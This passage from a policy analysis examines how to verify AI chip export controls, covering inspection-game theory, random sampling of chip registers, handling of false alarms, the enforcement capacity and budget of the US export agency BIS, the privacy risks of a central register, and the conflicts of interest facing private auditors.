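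This result depends on the inspector deciding visit by visit whether inspecting is worthwhile. If the inspector instead announces an inspection rate and credibly commits to it, holders will comply once the rate is high enough. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call such an inspector a leader. A law that required and funded a minimum number of random checks each year would provide this commitment.

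The result also changes when people copy others who seem to be doing well, instead of calculating the best strategy. In simulations by Ishikawa and Fontanari, high fines did suppress cheating, as did fines only slightly larger than the gain from cheating, but fines in between worked worst. When inspectors were extremely rare, neither the fine nor the gain affected the outcome. Chip smugglers may not behave like the simulated population, but an agency with few inspectors should be wary of relying on fines alone.

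A fixed quota of visits creates another problem, because the holder can count them. von Stengel (2014) works out the best schedule in *Recursive Inspection Games*. Suppose an inspector has one visit to use in 12 months, and the penalty for a detected violation equals the gain from an undetected one. The inspector should visit in the first month with probability 1/13, in the second with probability 1/12 if the visit is still unused, and so on. After the visit, the holder can cheat safely for the rest of the year. Fist and Grunewald propose drawing new serial numbers every two weeks, which leaves no such safe period.

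Von Stengel also allows the gain to jump, for example when a thief has taken enough plutonium for a bomb. A developer that collects enough chips for a prohibited training run is in a similar position. The best schedule is the same however large the jump is, but only if the penalty grows in proportion, which sanctions on a powerful state are unlikely to do.

### Putting a name to a missing chip

The $600 million fine in the company example requires proof that the company diverted all 10,000 chips. A sample of 210 will usually include none of the diverted chips, and occasionally one. If investigators can prove only that one chip is gone, the maximum fine is about $374,000, which is less than 1 percent of the profit, so the company would have no reason to stop even if it were certain to be caught.

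The register entry for a missing chip names its holder, and the register also lists every other chip that holder is supposed to have, so inspectors can go straight to those. Without a register, inspectors can count the chips in a data center, but they don't know how many should be there.

The entry also shows who sold the chip and when, which matters if the holder has disappeared. It has to be kept for as long as investigators can bring a case. They currently have five years, and Peters has asked Congress to extend this to ten, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*.

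A register can also make failing to account for a chip an offense in itself. BIS has already used record-keeping duties this way. According to Torres Trade Law, it accused an affiliate of the technology company Teledyne of not keeping records that its license required, including the model or serial numbers of products it had demonstrated in China. If chip owners had a similar duty, they would have to show where a missing chip went, and BIS would not have to prove that it had gone to China.

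Owners could still claim that somebody stole the chips. Baker therefore wants security requirements along the whole supply chain, to make it difficult to steal chips unnoticed. Inspectors could then trace a violation to a particular building or vehicle, its owner and the country it was in. The country matters most for an agreement between states, because the other parties can put pressure on a government more easily than on a foreign company.

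But a register that nobody checks contains only the holders' own claims. A holder who has sold 1,000 chips can leave them on the list with no chance of being caught, so the size of the fine makes no difference. With random checks, inspectors could pick any false entry, even though they look at only a small share of the register. The checks also give the other parties to an agreement evidence that does not come from the holder.

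### After one failed check

Most failed checks will have innocent explanations, and *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter from a book on inspection games, points out that both sides want to avoid false alarms. False alarms also weaken deterrence, which depends on how much more punishment a holder can expect if it cheats than if it doesn't. Punishing honest holders reduces that difference.

Suppose a company has 5,000 registered chips, and repairs and clerical errors have made 25 of the entries wrong. If inspectors check 100 chips, they have a 39 percent chance of finding at least one wrong entry. If a second company has the same number of mistakes but has also sold 100 chips, the chance rises to 92 percent. If a single failed check brought the full penalty, cheating would add only 53 percentage points to the risk of punishment, and many honest companies would be ruined.

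Inspectors can tell the two companies apart by checking more chips. In another 400, they would find about two errors at the honest company and ten missing or misrecorded chips at the other. If they do a full count whenever at least six chips in the second sample fail, they will catch the cheating company more than 90 percent of the time but do a full count at only about 2 percent of honest companies. A full count of 5,000 chips would take one inspector 25 days at 200 chips a day.

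The holder should have a chance to explain each failure before this happens, but the deadline should be short and the rest of the chips should be kept under observation. Otherwise the holder could use the time to buy replacements. A broken chip should have a repair record, and a corrected entry should match the previous owner's records. An honest mistake could carry a small fixed charge, enough to encourage careful records but less than the penalty for diversion.

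BIS has not always followed its own rules for acting on the results of its checks abroad. Specialists are supposed to submit unsatisfactory results to a supervisor within five days, then put the companies on a watch list or refer the case to investigators. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found 76 checks on exports to China and Hong Kong that were past their closing deadline, half of them open for more than a year. BIS had failed to open investigations in five of these cases and had left Chinese companies off the watch list in 13. It took action after the audit. Its software cannot remind supervisors of unfinished checks, so they have to look through the records one by one.

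Delays like these reduce deterrence, just as a smaller sample does. If a sample has a 90 percent chance of finding a violation but the agency acts on only two-thirds of its findings, a cheat faces a 60 percent chance of punishment.

### What inspections cost honest owners

Baker compared the burden of inspecting AI chips with the burden that states already accept from the IAEA. The estimates assume that a serious violation would need at least 10,000 chips for a year and that inspectors want a 90 percent chance of detecting it.

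| Annual burden | IAEA | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | About 2,900 | Roughly similar, for 100 to 1,000 large data centers |
| Items examined | About 165,000 | 58,000 to 580,000 |
| Output lost to interruptions | 0.002% of gross world product | 0.006% of gross world product |

Baker calls these back-of-the-envelope calculations, and some of the assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. Baker calculates the number of items for a stock of 2.5 billion chips, 125 times the number at the end of 2025. For the lost output, Baker assumes that AI chips produce the entire gross world product and that examining one chip takes 100 out of use for a day. With 20 million chips, the inspectors would examine only a few thousand a year.

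But the assumption about the size of a violation is optimistic. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, needs only 386 H100s for 30 days. To find a group that small, inspectors would have to examine 26 times as many chips in each round and hold a round every month.

A full census would be more disruptive. If inspectors took chips out of use in groups of 100 and examined every chip in a group on the same day, each chip would be out of use for one day a year, and owners would lose 0.27 percent of their capacity. That is about 45 times Baker's figure for sampling. Inspectors could instead read serial numbers without switching anything off, which would be much less disruptive but would not expose a good replica.

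### Who gets to see the register

Inspections can also reveal secrets. Harack and colleagues describe a "transparency-security tradeoff", in which the openness a state needs to prove its compliance may make the state less secure. They assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work, so inspectors could learn about much more than chips.

Governments have accepted similar risks before. Baker notes that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. But declaring a small cluster in an office building gives away more than declaring a missile silo, because only the silo is visible to satellites.

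A sample exposes only the sites that inspectors visit, while a central register exposes all of them. A spy who stole the register would learn how much computing power each company and government agency has and which buildings to attack, rob or infiltrate. Avellar and Grunewald list outdated technology among BIS's problems, so the agency would be a worrying place to keep the register.

One way to reduce the danger is to keep the list with the holders. Each holder would give the verifier only a digital fingerprint of every entry, as in the scheme Karamuk and colleagues propose for datasets, and reveal the entries the verifier draws. A thief who broke into the verifier's computers would not get the addresses. The verifier could still sample chips, but could no longer compare the full list with factory records to look for undeclared ones, or notice that two holders had registered the same chip.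 Measuring the coverage gap requires at least some shared information about every chip.

Whoever keeps an open register also gains power over the companies in it. BIS can already put a company on its trade blacklist or issue an order denying it exports. Both measures can take effect quickly and severely restrict the company's trade, according to Mondaq. A complete register would show the agency which companies depend most on chips it controls. A government could use this information to favor its own industry or punish critics.

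Negotiators of nuclear agreements had similar concerns. Baker's review found that they were under pressure to protect commercial secrets, keep national industries competitive and limit partiality. For chips, a government could separate the office that keeps the register from the one that imposes penalties, record every search and let companies appeal. Selecting sites at random also helps, because it leaves officials less freedom to inspect companies they dislike.

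### Can BIS do the work?

According to Aarne and Grunewald, BIS makes about 1,500 checks a year on users of all kinds of controlled exports and has one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia. If there were 20 million AI chips in stock, the site visits they recommend for those chips alone would number 16,800 a year, about 11 times the number of checks BIS now makes for all controlled exports.

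The agency has been growing for years. Its funded positions rose from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024, but GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that it had no long-term plan for the staff it needs. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". Kessler, who heads BIS, asked for the following increases:

| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
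|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

If checks grew in proportion to overseas staff, BIS could make about 3,900 a year, still less than a quarter of the visits proposed for AI chips.

As of early December 2026, Congress had not approved the increase. The administration wants $450 million for BIS as a whole, up from $235 million. The House Appropriations Committee has proposed the full amount, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $414.2 million. Agencies are operating at largely 2026 levels under a temporary measure that expires on December 11, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026).

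BIS has meanwhile made cheating more expensive. Its fines rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Kessler says that many companies had regarded export controls as a cost of doing business. In February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million settlement, the maximum the law allowed, with Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking machines.

Peters adds that enforcement brings in more than it costs. In fiscal year 2025 it had $87 million in funding and produced about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. That is a good argument for a larger budget, but revenue is a poor measure of deterrence. Avenhaus notes that if ticket inspectors checked every passenger, everyone would pay the fare and there would be no fines to collect.

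### Private auditors and who pays them

Aarne and Grunewald propose private audits in which BIS would approve each auditor's plan and penalize auditors that failed to follow theirs. BIS could make an audit a condition of an export license or exempt audited exports from needing a license. Possible auditors include accounting firms, testing companies such as SGS and TÜV, and manufacturers.

The main attraction is that the number of auditors could grow with the number of chips without Congress having to approve each new post. Aarne and Grunewald estimate, with high uncertainty, that BIS would need three people for two to five months to start the program and 6 to 14 people to run it. BIS has some relevant experience from a program in which it vets trusted foreign buyers, reads their reports and arranges site visits.

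Auditors who depend on the importers for their income have a reason not to find violations. Economists tested this in a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Greenstone reports that the auditors systematically recorded emissions as just below the legal limit when the true levels were typically higher. When the economists changed the market to reward accurate reporting, auditors reported more truthfully and declared far fewer polluting plants compliant.

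Financial auditing has the same weakness. ProMarket cites the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, also sold it consulting services. Researchers have struggled to show that mandatory audits benefit companies or markets. Employing inspectors directly doesn't guarantee their independence either. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, the auditor worked for the manufacturer, and the buyer paid for his entertainment.

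Direct employment can work better in other settings. *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution* (Palmarozzo, 2023) found that a global clothing brand's own auditors recorded more violations at its suppliers than outside auditors did. But the brand was the suppliers' customer and could take its business elsewhere, whereas a chip company that inspects its buyers risks losing a sale every time it finds a problem.

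The Gujarat results suggest keeping private auditors but no longer letting importers choose them. BIS could assign an auditor to each site at random and pay it from a fund to which all importers contribute. It could also repeat a random sample of the audits. If auditors had falsified 5 percent of 16,800 visits, 45 repeat visits would have a 90 percent chance of exposing at least one false report. An audit firm that could lose its accreditation for all its clients would then have a strong reason to supervise its staff. The chance of a repeat visit to any one site would still be less than 1 percent, which might not deter an individual auditor from taking a bribe, so BIS would also need to protect and reward colleagues who reported it.

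Under an international agreement, neither Washington nor Beijing would accept an auditor licensed by the other. The parties would need their own inspectors or an international body. Baker points out that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. International inspectors started with research reactors before they covered all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they agreed to inspections of long-range ones. Audits of exported chips could be a similar first step, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest, because they would test the methods before governments had to rely on them to check each other.
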